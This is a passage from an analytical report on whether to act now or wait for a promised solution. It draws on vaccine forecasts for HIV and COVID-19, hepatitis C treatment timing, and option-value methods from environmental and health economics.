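All three groups were too pessimistic, but to different degrees. McAndrew and colleagues' forecasters gave an 80% range of November 2020 to August 2022, which included the true date. The specialists' average "soonest" dates were later than the actual dates for both milestones in the table, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too late. Good Judgment's 9% is harder to criticize, because events with a 9% chance happen about one time in eleven, and one case can't show whether the estimate was unreasonable. Rounding it down to zero would still have been a mistake.

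The forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In August 2020, McAndrew and colleagues' group expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be about 50% effective, but the first one was 95% effective in its trial. The group gave its highest estimate to vaccines made from pieces of viral protein, and a lower one to the DNA and RNA type that came first.

Forecasters' dates for a COVID-19 vaccine improved as evidence came in. When McAndrew and colleagues asked in August 2020, the median date for emergency authorisation in the United States was February 2021. In September, it was January 2021. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial result in November, the crowd in Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020) expected 10 million people to have received a highly effective vaccine by February 2021. Metaculus settled a similar question, *When will a vaccine targeted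 at the 2019 novel coronavirus*, on 30 January. By then, the forecast was much less useful for planning, because governments had needed it months earlier to decide how long to keep restrictions in place.

### What distinguished the two cases beforehand

Forecasters could not have used the past record of vaccines to predict different outcomes for HIV and COVID-19 vaccines, because nobody had made a human vaccine against a virus of either family and the usual development time was the same. The useful evidence was about the viruses themselves and the work under way.

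The most informative fact was whether people recover from the disease. A vaccine imitates an infection so that the immune system will remember it, which is promising if natural infection leads to recovery and later protection. Most people with COVID-19 recovered, but Randal noted in 1984 that no one was known to have recovered from AIDS. Anthony Fauci, who led US research on infectious diseases for decades, later said in VAX Report that researchers can follow nature's example to develop vaccines against other viruses, but that doing so with HIV leads them into trouble.

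Other obstacles became clear only later. Scientific American explains that HIV destroys the cells that store the immune system's memory. It also mutates so fast that one person may carry more varieties after six years than all the human flu strains circulating worldwide in a year. Nobody could have expected Heckler to know this in April 1984, when it was not yet clear that two laboratories had found the same virus, but not knowing it was a reason to forecast a wide range of outcomes. By contrast, experts told Jacobson in April 2020 that they saw nothing about the new coronavirus that would make a vaccine unusually hard to produce. In a later survey, *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, specialists ranked poor knowledge of the target among the more serious obstacles to vaccine development in general.

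The two projects had also reached different stages. Heckler had a newly identified virus and a blood test. When Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed their experts in the summer of 2020, three COVID-19 vaccines were in phase III trials, eight in phase II and eleven in phase I (*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, 2022).

Having several candidates improves the chance that at least one will work, but how much depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. The experts put the chance that the first large trial would show no benefit at 40%. If three candidates each had that chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, all three would fail only 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If a shared cause would make them all fail together, the chance would stay at 40%. HIV candidates shared such a cause, since none could produce antibodies against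 enough strains. It is best to keep p separate from λ because more projects can bring a workable solution sooner but don't help much if the whole approach is wrong.

COVID-19 vaccines could be tested much faster than HIV vaccines. So many people were catching COVID-19 that researchers needed only months to see a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The HIV vaccine AIDSVAX took five years to test, and the RV144 trial took six. If each attempt takes that long, developers learn slowly from their failures, and a forecaster should assume a lower arrival rate even when the solution can work.

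Some people read this evidence well. A forecaster writing for UnHerd (2020) recalled telling friends in May that regulators would probably authorise a vaccine by the end of the year, and explaining his reasons in detail in August. But a correct forecast reported in December is weak evidence that others could have known in May, because people who made equally confident wrong forecasts have less reason to mention them.

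### Updating the forecast when nothing arrives

If years pass and a promised solution hasn't arrived, the forecaster should become less confident that it can work. The delay is only weak evidence at first, since even workable solutions often take a long time.

Let S(t) be the chance that a workable solution would still not have arrived after t years. Nothing will have arrived by year t if the solution cannot work, which has a probability of 1 − p, or if it can work but is late, which has a probability of p × S(t). The chance that it can work, given that it has not arrived, is the second probability as a share of the total:

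P(can work) = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

If the arrival rate λ is constant, the probability S(t) that a workable project is still unfinished after t years is e^(−λt). In the invented example, this probability is about 0.37 after ten years. Out of 1,000 such projects, 800 would be workable and 200 would not. After ten years, about 294 of the workable projects and all 200 of the others would still be unfinished, so about 60% of the unfinished projects (294 out of 494) would be workable.

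| Years without arrival | Chance that it can work | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 38% |
| 20 | 35% | 22% |
| 40 | 7% | 4% |

A planner who keeps using the original 51% therefore makes a larger error each decade. The mistake is easy to make when each new team presents its project as a fresh start.

The formula assumes that the solution either can work or can't, that people would notice its arrival, and that the delay is the only new evidence. The figures in the table also assume a constant arrival rate, which is often unrealistic. If trials and construction take at least eight years, the solution's absence after eight years is not evidence against it, and the chance that it can work is still 80%. After 20 years the chance would be 55%, because only the last 12 years provide evidence against the solution. The rate can also change when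 funders spend more or lose interest.

The largest weakness is that nobody knows λ exactly. Suppose the forecaster thinks the arrival rate is equally likely to be 18% or 2% a year, which still averages 10%. After 40 years without arrival, the chance that the solution can work is then 47%, not 7%, because the delay has mostly ruled out the faster rate. But the chance of arrival in the next ten years is only about 9%, so a planner who needs results within a decade would make much the same decision with either estimate. For most budgets, the chance of arrival within the planning period is more useful than the chance that the solution can work.

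HIV is a good test of these limits. Someone who had applied the invented figures in 1984 would now put the chance that a vaccine can work at about 6%. Metaculus forecasters are far more hopeful. In 2025, their central estimate for the approval of an HIV vaccine with at least 50% efficacy was January 2035. They could cite evidence the simple formula omits, such as the discovery of antibodies that stop many strains and the attempts to produce them by vaccination. That evidence justifies a probability higher than 6%, but it is weaker support for a date as early as 2035, because a vaccine that has protected no one in a large trial would have to pass every remaining stage in less than a decade.

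### Forecasters' incentives

People who know most about a promised solution often benefit if others expect it soon. When Heckler spoke in 1984, the Reagan administration had faced three years of accusations that it was ignoring AIDS, and MIT Technology Review describes it as keen to advertise progress. Developers have a similar motive when they need money. Mark Feinberg, who heads the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, has said that an effective vaccine is on the horizon. GeekWeek's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało*, a Polish article that quotes him, also reports that funding cuts are forcing research teams to scale back. He may well be right, but he would have reason to say so whether the vaccine was ten years away or thirty. His statement should therefore change a forecast very little, though the data behind it could change it more.

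Press coverage of the 2026 monkey study shows how much the choice of result matters. The Free Press Journal's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* reported that about 44% of the animals made broadly neutralising antibodies, and quoted one of the project's leaders calling it "a huge success". Hindustan Times reported that only one animal reached the protective level. Both can be true, but the second result is closer to what a planner needs to know. De Miguel's *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* reports that no HIV vaccine has yet been shown to protect people in large trials.

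Independent forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine of the company's questions, including when Disney World and New York's schools would reopen. It reports *Brier scores* below 0.2 on eight of the nine, on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a complete miss. The company had forecast more than 40 questions about the pandemic, some of them on vaccines. A strong record on reopenings is not evidence of skill on vaccine dates, so a buyer should ask for scores on every question of the relevant kind.

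Experts can also be cautious out of self-interest, since they may lose credibility if they promise a vaccine too early but are less likely to be blamed if one arrives sooner than they predicted. This may have contributed to the 2020 forecasts that put vaccines later than they arrived, though McAndrew and colleagues explain more simply that forecasters had little to go on except the slower history of ordinary vaccines.

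Scoring forecasters by a rule that rewards honesty reduces these problems. McAndrew and colleagues used the *log score*, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The combined forecast of experts and trained forecasters was more accurate than the typical individual's on five of six questions, although it was never the most accurate of all. Trained forecasters scored somewhat higher than experts on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the experts did better on both questions about approval dates. Only 6 of the 26 questions could be scored, so this is weak evidence for choosing one group over the other.

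A planner can still use developers' knowledge without relying on their optimism. Developers can say which trials they will run, how many people they will enrol and when the results are due. People with no stake in the project can estimate the probability of meeting each date. If the developers miss their own dates for early steps, such as enrolling the first patients, the planner can forecast a later arrival without waiting years for the promised date to pass.

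## Calculating whether to act now or wait

A decision-maker can use estimates of p and λ to calculate how much the available intervention is likely to achieve before something better replaces it. For some measures, the forecast makes no difference to the decision, because their costs stop when their benefits do. It matters much more when the costs come first, as in treating hepatitis C.

### The value of a measure until its replacement arrives

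Let D be the number of deaths a year without any intervention. The available intervention averts aD deaths a year until the promised solution replaces it.

The benefit t years from now counts only if the solution has not arrived by then, which has a probability of e^(−λt) if the solution can work. Discounting multiplies that benefit by e^(−rt). The expected value today of the benefit at time t is therefore aD × e^(−(r + λ)t), and adding this up over all future time gives:

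Expected discounted deaths averted = aD / (r + λ)

The arrival rate is in effect added to the discount rate. A measure with a 10% yearly chance of replacement, discounted at 3%, is worth as much as a permanent measure discounted at 13%.

In the invented example, aD is 3,000 deaths a year.

| Assumption about the promised solution | Calculation | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to arrive eventually | 3,000 / 0.13 | 23,100 |
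| Never arrives | 3,000 / 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 80% chance that it can work | 0.8 × 23,100 + 0.2 × 100,000 | 38,500 |

More than half of the 38,500 comes from the one-in-five chance that the solution never arrives, because the available intervention would then keep saving lives indefinitely. A planner who assumed the solution would arrive in exactly ten years would get 25,900, about a third too low.

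The "never" case also depends heavily on how far ahead the planner counts. If the planner counts only 30 years, the expected total falls from 38,500 to about 30,000, and the "never" case accounts for 40% of that total. Without discounting, the total for "never" has no limit, so people who reject discounting for lives have to choose an end date.

### Measures paid for year by year

Suppose the available intervention costs c dollars a year until the promised solution arrives. The same reasoning gives an expected discounted cost of c / (r + λ). Dividing this by the deaths averted cancels r + λ and leaves c / aD, which is this year's cost divided by this year's benefit. The ratio is the same if the solution might never work, because uncertainty about how long the intervention will run changes total cost and total benefit in the same proportion.

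A decision-maker can therefore judge such a measure on its value this year alone. If it is good value, it is worth buying whether the promised solution is two years away or fifty.

Payment terms change this. Suppose the invented intervention is available either for $9 million a year or for a single payment of $300 million that funds it permanently. If the promised solution never arrives, the two options have the same discounted cost.

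| Assumption about the promised solution | Cost per death averted, paid yearly | Cost per death averted, paid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance that it can work | $3,000 | $7,800 |
| Sure to arrive eventually | $3,000 | $13,000 |

A funder whose next best programme averts a death for $5,000 should choose the yearly contract over the single payment. If the seller offers only the single payment, the funder needs to know how likely the promised solution is.

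The one-year rule applies only if the measure starts working soon after the money is spent, is cheap to stop, and does not delay the promised solution or make it less effective. Few real programmes meet all these conditions perfectly. Even a bed-net campaign has to train staff and buy nets that last for several years. But if a programme recovers its costs within two or three years, the case for funding it depends only slightly on a solution expected in ten.

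### The break-even probability

When costs come at the start, the decision-maker can calculate the *break-even probability*, the chance of the promised solution arriving at which acting now and waiting are equally good. Let G be what acting now gains over waiting if the solution never arrives, and L what acting now loses if it does. The two choices are equal when the chance of arrival is:

Break-even probability = G / (G + L)

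The funder's $300 million would avert 60,000 deaths in the next best programme. If the promised solution can't work, buying the intervention outright would avert 100,000, so G is 40,000. If the solution can work, buying would avert only about 23,100, so L is about 36,900. The break-even probability is then 52%, well below the invented forecast of 80%.

A planner can use this result without being able to defend an exact forecast. Experts who disagree about whether p is 70% or 90% would still make the same decision about this purchase. The planner needs a better estimate only if p may be close to 50%.

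Acting now can also make a later solution less effective, for example if wide use of a weak drug breeds resistance to a stronger one. Suppose that using the invented intervention causes the promised solution, once it arrives, to avert s fewer deaths a year. The expected discounted loss is s × pλ / (r(r + λ)), or about 20.5 × s. This equals the 38,500 deaths that the intervention averts when s is about 1,900, which is 23% of the 8,000 deaths a year that the promised solution would otherwise avert. If s is lower, deploying the intervention is still worthwhile on health grounds.

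The effect is similar when deployment and development compete for a single budget. In the invented example, a year spent on deployment averts about 3,000 deaths but delays development by a year. If the planner counts all future years, that delay leads to nearly 5,000 additional deaths. Over a short enough period, deploying first averts more deaths, as in the comparison of deployment and development at the start of this report.

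### Hepatitis C treatment in 1996

Patients taking a course of drugs for hepatitis C pay for it and suffer its side effects now, while the benefit, less cirrhosis (severe scarring) and liver cancer, comes mostly years later. Salomon and colleagues analysed the treatment decision with a *Markov model*, which moves patients between states of health at regular intervals according to fixed probabilities. The patients pass through stages of liver scarring, and some develop cirrhosis, liver failure or cancer.

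Interferon cured 11% of patients and had looked good value at $8,700 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), until Salomon and colleagues compared it with waiting three years for the combination, which cured 42%. They deliberately favoured interferon by assuming that the combination would cost $11,800 against interferon's $2,500, that its side effects would take 27 healthy days from the average patient against interferon's 18, and that patients not cured by interferon would respond to the combination as well as anyone else.

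Simple arithmetic with these assumptions shows the choice the patient faced. It leaves out discounting, and deaths and dropouts during the three years.

| For every 100 patients | Interferon now, then the combination if it fails | Wait for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Patients cured | 48 | 42 |
| Healthy days lost to side effects | 4,200 | 2,700 |
| Cost of treatment | $1.30 million | $1.18 million |

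Treating patients immediately cures more of them, because each gets two chances at a cure. Waiting still produced more health in the full model, partly because of discounting. The extra cures improved health far in the future, so a 3% discount rate reduced the value of that gain, whereas interferon's side effects came immediately. Without discounting, immediate treatment looked better, but its cost-effectiveness ratio was still much worse than $8,700 per QALY.

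The health advantage of waiting was small. Immediate treatment gave less health at higher cost even if the combination was five years away, but with that wait the health difference was only 0.002 QALYs, or about one healthy day. With a one-year wait it was 0.03 QALYs, which the article equates with 110 healthy days, although 0.03 of a year is about 11 days. The BMJ has attached a correction to the article, so anyone reusing its figures should check the corrected version.

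Salomon and colleagues then treated the combination's arrival as uncertain. If it was not available in year three, patients who had waited took interferon then. As mentioned, waiting was better on both health and cost when the chance of arrival was above 50%. When the chance was 30% or lower, immediate interferon cost less than $50,000 per QALY, a common American limit for good value.

When the chance of a new treatment arriving was between 30% and 50%, immediate treatment cost more than $50,000 per QALY. At 40%, someone who cared only about health might have taken interferon, while an insurer with a $50,000 limit would have preferred to wait. The break-even probability therefore depends on how much the decision-maker will pay for health as well as on the medicine.

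In another scenario, closer to a constant arrival rate, the chance that the combination had arrived rose by ten percentage points a year, reaching 50% after five years. Compared with waiting, immediate treatment then gained 0.007 QALYs, less than three days of healthy life, and cost $800 more. This works out to more than $115,000 per QALY, over 13 times the figure from the conventional analysis.

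Analysts can compare health gains with costs by calculating *net monetary benefit*, the value placed on the health gained minus the extra cost. *Estimating cost-effectiveness associated with all-oral regimen for chronic hepatitis C in China* used this measure to compare immediate interferon-based treatment with delays of up to five years. In Salomon and colleagues' scenario, immediate treatment gains 0.007 QALYs per patient, worth $350 at $50,000 per QALY. Subtracting the extra cost of $800 gives a net benefit of −$450. At $100,000 per QALY, the net benefit is −$100, so waiting is still slightly better.

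### Patients who waited for the new drugs of 2011–2014

Doctors faced the same decision on a large scale when *direct-acting antivirals*, which attack the virus itself, became available. The first two, telaprevir and boceprevir, reached the market in 2011, but patients still had to take them with interferon and ribavirin. Shiffman and Benhamou (2013) wrote that this triple therapy worked in a high percentage of patients but had significant side effects. Interferon-free pills seemed close, so many doctors delayed treatment to wait for them, a practice known as *warehousing*.

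In a poll covered by Hep Magazine's *Most Docs Tell Their Hep C Patients*, 60% of physicians said they were delaying patients' treatment. One in five volunteered that they had started doing so within the past six months, compared with 5% in a poll half a year earlier. Two more drugs, simeprevir and sofosbuvir, had just gone to regulators for approval. An associate director at BioTrends Research Group, which ran the poll, said in the firm's *The majority of physicians that treat hepatitis C virus HCV have begun* that this step had made doctors hopeful. Doctors were therefore changing their decisions as the new drugs' expected arrival came closer, much as the 1996 model implies they should.

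A later survey of 168 practices by Palak, Livoti and Audibert found that 81% had held patients back in the previous three years, and that these practices had held back 40% of their patients. All three worked for the Deerfield Institute, which also paid for help writing the article. Like the poll, the survey relied on what practices reported.

Some of the patients who went untreated had no real choice. *Individualized Treatment of Genotype 1 Naïve Patients* followed 621 candidates for treatment in Italy, 33% of whom went untreated, mostly because interferon might have made their livers fail. In *The Lived Experience of Patients Utilizing Second-Generation Direct-Acting Antiviral*, one man recalled having so few platelets that the earlier treatment could have killed him. For such patients, the available treatment could do more harm than good, so waiting was right even if the better drugs were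 far off.

Money also affected who waited. During the European economic crisis, *Therapeutic algorithms for chronic hepatitis C in the DAA era* argued that health services could not afford to give everyone triple therapy, even though it was cost-effective. It proposed treating people who needed help soon and were likely to respond, and delaying treatment for those who were less likely to respond and could safely wait.

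### The harm and benefit of deferring treatment

People with advanced liver damage had the most to lose from delaying hepatitis C treatment. aidsmap's *Another study confirms detrimental effects of delaying hepatitis C treatment* describes research using FIB-4, a score that estimates liver scarring from age and blood tests. The study's figures come from treatment with interferon.

| FIB-4 score when treatment began | Reduction in clinical events | Reduction in deaths |
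|---|---|---|
| Below 1.00 | 41% | 36% |
| Below 1.45 | 39% | 40% |
| Below 3.25 | 34% | 45% |
| Above 3.25 (advanced disease) | 11% | 25% |

The benefit of treatment was similar in the first three groups and much smaller in the last, partly because interferon is less likely to clear the virus once cirrhosis has developed. Patients who waited too long therefore suffered more damage and had a lower chance of cure. This supports deferring treatment for patients with mild disease if doctors check them regularly. But the first three groups overlap, so the figures can't show how much risk a patient runs as the score rises from 1 to 3.

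Even a short delay in treatment was dangerous for people with cirrhosis. *Impact of universal access to hepatitis C therapy on HIV-infected patients* followed 3,474 people in southern Spain with both HIV and hepatitis C for six months in 2015, as the national health service introduced the new drugs. Of the 761 with cirrhosis, 52 (6.8%) developed liver failure. If that rate stayed constant, about a quarter would develop it within two years. Some of the 761 began treatment during the six months, and HIV tends to speed up liver damage, so this is only a rough guide to the risk of delay for other patients.

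Warehousing should not be blamed for most of the severe liver disease of that period. *Missed opportunities in HCV care* examined people with diagnosed hepatitis C who developed end-stage liver disease. Among those who reached that stage in 2010–2012, 85% had never been treated and 13% had been treated late. Among those who reached it in 2019–2021, years after better drugs arrived, 48% had never been treated. The better drugs had clearly helped, but many patients missed out on treatment for reasons unrelated to waiting for a better drug.

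Patients who could safely wait stood to gain a lot. *Assessment of cost of innovation versus the value of health gains* projected the lifetime results of successive treatments in the United States and compared them with those of interferon and ribavirin.

| Treatment | QALYs gained per patient | Change in lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|
| First triple therapies | 0.433 | +$22,079 |
| Later triple therapies | 1.021 | +$13,055 |
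| Pills without interferon | 1.622 | −$14,120 |

A patient who skipped the first triple therapies and took the pills instead would gain about 1.2 QALYs, minus any QALYs lost to the delay. For most patients, this probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because those not cured by triple therapy could often take the pills later. The available treatment was also much better than in 1996. Triple therapy cleared the virus in 73.7% of the patients who took it in the Italian study, compared with 11% for interferon alone in the 1996 model. The case for waiting in 2012 or 2013 therefore depended more on avoiding side effects and on the wait being short.

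The drugs arrived, but many patients didn't get them promptly. Palak and colleagues studied a combination of ledipasvir and sofosbuvir that became available in the United States in late 2014. Half of the eligible patients had completed treatment or were taking it. Insurers had refused to cover 21%, and another 19% were waiting for a decision.

*Initial uptake, time to treatment, and real-world effectiveness of all-oral direct-acting antivirals* found that only 15% of patients at one Indiana health system had started the new drugs after two years. Patients with cirrhosis started sooner, and those who paid for themselves were much less likely to start.

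Clinics had capacity limits too. After the 2011 approvals, waiting lists formed because patients who had put off treatment came forward together, according to aidsmap's *Which patients should be prioritised for new hepatitis C treatments?*. The problem did not recur everywhere. In Palak and colleagues' survey, 92% of practices said they could handle their patients.

A patient deciding whether to wait needs to estimate the chance of receiving the new drug, which can be much lower than the chance of its approval. Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 90% chance of reaching the market within three years, and a 60% chance that the insurer will then pay for it. The chance of receiving it is 54%, barely above the 50% threshold in Salomon and colleagues' model. A patient who looked only at the drug's progress through trials would think the chance was well above that threshold.

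### Urgent harm and good present treatments

The case for waiting in 1996 does not apply when harm is urgent. If a patient may die before the promised solution arrives, acting now can be better even if the solution comes on time. When it is, no probability of arrival justifies waiting. Salomon and colleagues thought their approach was more relevant to slowly progressing diseases with poor treatments and steady research, such as cystic fibrosis and Parkinson's disease.

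A good present treatment also weakens the case for waiting, because a better one can add little. L is then small compared with G, which moves the break-even probability towards 100%. If taking the present treatment gives a patient five more healthy years than waiting when nothing better arrives, and one fewer when something does, the patient should wait only if the chance of a better treatment arriving is above 83%.

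Once the new hepatitis C pills were available, the next expected improvement was a lower price when the patents expired. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of treatment timing considering the future entry of lower-cost generics* (Heath, 2018) compared starting ledipasvir and sofosbuvir immediately at the patented price with waiting for cheaper generics. Immediate treatment was almost always more cost-effective. Waiting was worthwhile only if the generics cost less than 16.4% of the patented price.

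When a disease is infectious, delaying treatment also harms the people whom untreated patients infect. *Early treatment of acute hepatitis C infection is cost-effective in HIV-infected men-who-have-sex-with-men* modelled the Dutch epidemic with the new drugs already in use. Treating people soon after infection, instead of waiting until they had moderate liver scarring, prevented about 7,460 infections over 40 years, gained 3,425 QALYs and reduced total costs from €98.4 million to €68.3 million. A few years' delay might do little harm to a patient's own liver, but a health service also has to count the infections that early treatment would prevent.

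## Irreversible spending and the value of waiting for information

The act-or-wait calculation uses today's forecast. But a decision-maker who waits often learns more, such as whether a promised solution has passed its trial, and can then make a better-informed choice. This gain, the option value of waiting, is largest when money spent now is a *sunk cost*, which nobody can recover if the programme turns out to be a mistake.

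### A two-period example

This example, also invented, is separate from the disease example and leaves out discounting. A programme costs 100 at the start and averts harm worth 20 a year for ten years, but there is a 50% chance that it becomes obsolete after the first year and averts no further harm.

A decision-maker who commits now gets 20 in the first year and a 50% chance of another 180. The expected benefit is 110, so the programme is worth 10 after its cost of 100. A decision-maker who waits a year learns whether the programme is obsolete before paying for it. If it is obsolete, they spend nothing. If it is not, they spend 100 on the remaining nine years of benefit, worth 180, and gain 80. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 40.

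A decision-maker using a conventional analysis would approve the programme today, because its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Waiting is still better by 30. They give up 20 of benefit in the first year but avoid a 50% chance of wasting 100.

In this kind of choice, acting now is better if the first year's benefit is greater than the chance of obsolescence multiplied by the unrecoverable cost, a threshold of 50 here. If the programme averted harm worth 60 in its first year instead of 20, starting now would be worth 50 and waiting would still be worth 40. If the chance of obsolescence were only 10%, the threshold would fall to 10, and even the original programme should start at once.

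Waiting has no value if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. After a year, they would face a cost of 100 for an expected benefit of 90, and should drop the programme.

### The origins of option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the problem as a choice between preserving and developing a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the future benefits of developing and preserving the land become clear only in the second period. Analysts who replace these uncertain benefits with their averages undervalue preservation, because they ignore the owner's chance to learn more before deciding whether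 to develop.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. A company can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. It holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the company's option, so Dixit and Pindyck count the option's value as part of the factory's cost.

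Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent, but OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites later work by Traeger showing they are related but distinct. In the two-period example, learning is worth 40 to someone who has already decided to wait, because waiting without learning is worth nothing. Being able to wait is worth only 30, because committing now would gain 10. The 30 is the figure to use when choosing between acting and waiting.

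Few studies have measured option value, and their results vary. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend a year learning more was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Such a small survey of stated preferences is weak evidence of a general pattern. A planner should therefore get the basic costs and benefits right before refining the estimate of option value.

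### Sunk costs and irreversible harm

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, which weighs against the case for waiting to avoid spending that cannot be recovered. The ranking depends on whether the harm or the spending is larger.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses the example of a hypothetical policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. In ten years, people will learn whether the damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, each equally likely. At a 4% discount rate, the policy's expected benefits exceed its costs by $0.5 billion, so under a conventional analysis it should be adopted now.

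Waiting ten years postpones the cost and gives a 50% chance of never paying it. It also allows ten more years of emissions, which will continue after that if the damage turns out to be low. The table compares the present values of these savings and losses.

| Assumption | Saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
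| Only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

In the second row, emissions during the delay do damage for longer, which reverses the decision. In the third, average damage is the same as in the first row but more uncertain, and the case for waiting is stronger because society would regret spending the $2 billion only if the damage turned out to be low. Society would adopt the policy anyway if the damage turned out to be high.

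Pindyck also considered policies whose costs are partly recoverable. With the original figures, acting now would be better if cancelling the policy after ten years recovered more than about 75% of its cost.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) reviewed economic models of climate change and found no agreement on whether the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered more than the irreversible damage from warming. In several models the sunk cost mattered more, which favoured moving slowly. In one of these, warming built up gradually enough that governments could make up for a late start with slightly larger cuts later. But these models left out catastrophes. Models that included them could favour earlier and stricter cuts if the risk rose strongly with the concentration of greenhouse gases.

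Pindyck cautioned that the catastrophes in those models were largely assumed rather than estimated from data. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, also writes that the economic effect is often larger, but re-examines that result for cases with an avoidable tipping point. When a tipping point is possible, a model that leaves it out is not a reliable basis for deciding to wait.

### Paying for information

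A decision-maker can pay for research to get information sooner instead of waiting for it. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average gain from knowing the answer before deciding, so no study of the question can be worth more than that.

In the two-period example, someone who knew today whether the programme would become obsolete would buy it only if it would not become obsolete. This gives them a 50% chance of gaining 100, an expected value of 50, compared with 10 for committing without the information. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 to someone who has to decide today, but only 10 to someone who can wait a year, because they will learn the answer by then anyway.

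Real studies can be wrong. If a study gave the right answer 80% of the time, a decision-maker who bought the programme only after a favourable result would expect to gain 32. The study would be worth 22, and a decision-maker who had to pay more than that for it would be better off committing without it.

*Appraising the value of evidence generation activities* (Woods, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) uses a simplified model of HIV in Zambia to estimate how much research is worth when its cost comes out of the budget for care. In the model, planners divide a fixed budget among nine provinces and three measures: drugs for people already ill with HIV, male circumcision, which lowers men's risk of infection, and early treatment for people diagnosed through outreach testing. The planners are uncertain how common HIV is in each province, how well the measures prevent transmission and how much they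 cost.

Suppose the annual budget is $20 per person. Research that cost $1 per person and removed all this uncertainty would leave $19 for services, but health would still improve overall because planners would spend the remaining money better. At $3, the gain from better planning would equal the loss of care, and at $5 the research would do more harm than good. The true limit is below $3 because no real study removes all uncertainty. Woods and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, not as advice for Zambia.

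Information was worth little in the model when budgets were small, because the programme had to treat everyone already ill before paying for anything else, so research could hardly change its plans. Information was also worth less when officials could move money between provinces, because they could correct a poor plan later. A health ministry that cannot afford a large survey may therefore get some of the same benefit by relaxing its rules on moving money between provinces.

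### How health agencies can use option value

*Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies* (Palmer and Smith, 1999) argued that agencies should set a stricter standard for a new technology when its value is uncertain, its cost is hard to recover and the decision can wait. In the paper's example, a technology costs £4,500 and yields benefits forever, with a 40% chance of £400 a year and a 60% chance of £200 a year. At a 5% discount rate, adopting it now has an expected net value of £1,100. Waiting a year to learn the actual benefit, then adopting the technology only if the benefit is £400 a year, has an expected net value of £1,333.

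They also adapted a formula from Dixit and Pindyck for a technology whose estimated value moves up and down at random, with no overall trend. An agency should adopt it only when its value is at least β/(β − 1) times its cost, where:

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in value. With r at 5% and σ at 10%, the value must be at least 1.37 times the cost. An agency that normally pays up to £20,000 per QALY should therefore pay no more than about £14,600 per QALY to adopt the technology immediately. If σ is 20%, the limit falls to about £10,700.

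This formula suits changing prices better than missing medical evidence, because waiting doesn't show whether a treatment works unless someone studies it. Eckermann and Willan's *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) therefore measures the option value of delay by what a trial is expected to reveal. If adoption is irreversible, delaying it to run a trial is better than adopting without one when the information is worth more than the cost of getting it, which includes the health lost by patients who go without the treatment during the trial.

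If an agency can reverse its decision, it may do better to adopt the treatment and run the trial at the same time. But reversal costs make the agency less likely to withdraw a poor treatment, and reduce the benefit of withdrawing it. These costs are easy to overlook. Palmer and Smith point out that even a screening programme that needs little equipment may be hard to withdraw once people expect it.

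An agency that wants to delay adopting a treatment while a trial runs can recommend it *only in research*, so patients receive it only as part of a study. *Making a decision to wait for more evidence* (Chalkidou, Hoy and Littlejohns, 2007) makes an ethical case for this restriction, since new treatments in randomised trials are as likely to be worse than standard treatment as they are to be better. *Evidence-based decision making* (Chalkidou, Lord and colleagues, 2008) uses British and American cases to argue that the restriction is appropriate when the value of keeping options open offsets the cost of delay.

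*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applied this reasoning in the UK to repairing a swollen aorta, the body's main artery, from inside the blood vessel. The health service would lose little equipment spending if it reversed its decision, but surgeons would need continuing training and the operation was irreversible for patients. There were no randomised trials. Because few patients were eligible, perfect information was worth only about £11 million, too little to justify a large, long trial. Most of the uncertainty was about deaths from the operation, and a short trial or a well-designed observational study could resolve it. The analysis therefore favoured using the repair "only in research".

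The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on measures such as screening, also has a research-only category. *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* reports that when evidence is insufficient, the task force considers the burden of disease, possible harms, current practice and costs, including the cost of withdrawing a measure that proves ineffective.

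Some governments pay for a promising treatment while they collect the missing evidence, an arrangement called *coverage with evidence development*. *Innovations that reach the patient* describes a Dutch pilot of this kind for a test that uses 70 genes to predict the course of breast cancer. Patients get access sooner than if the insurer waited for complete evidence, but the insurer has to be willing to stop paying if the results are poor.

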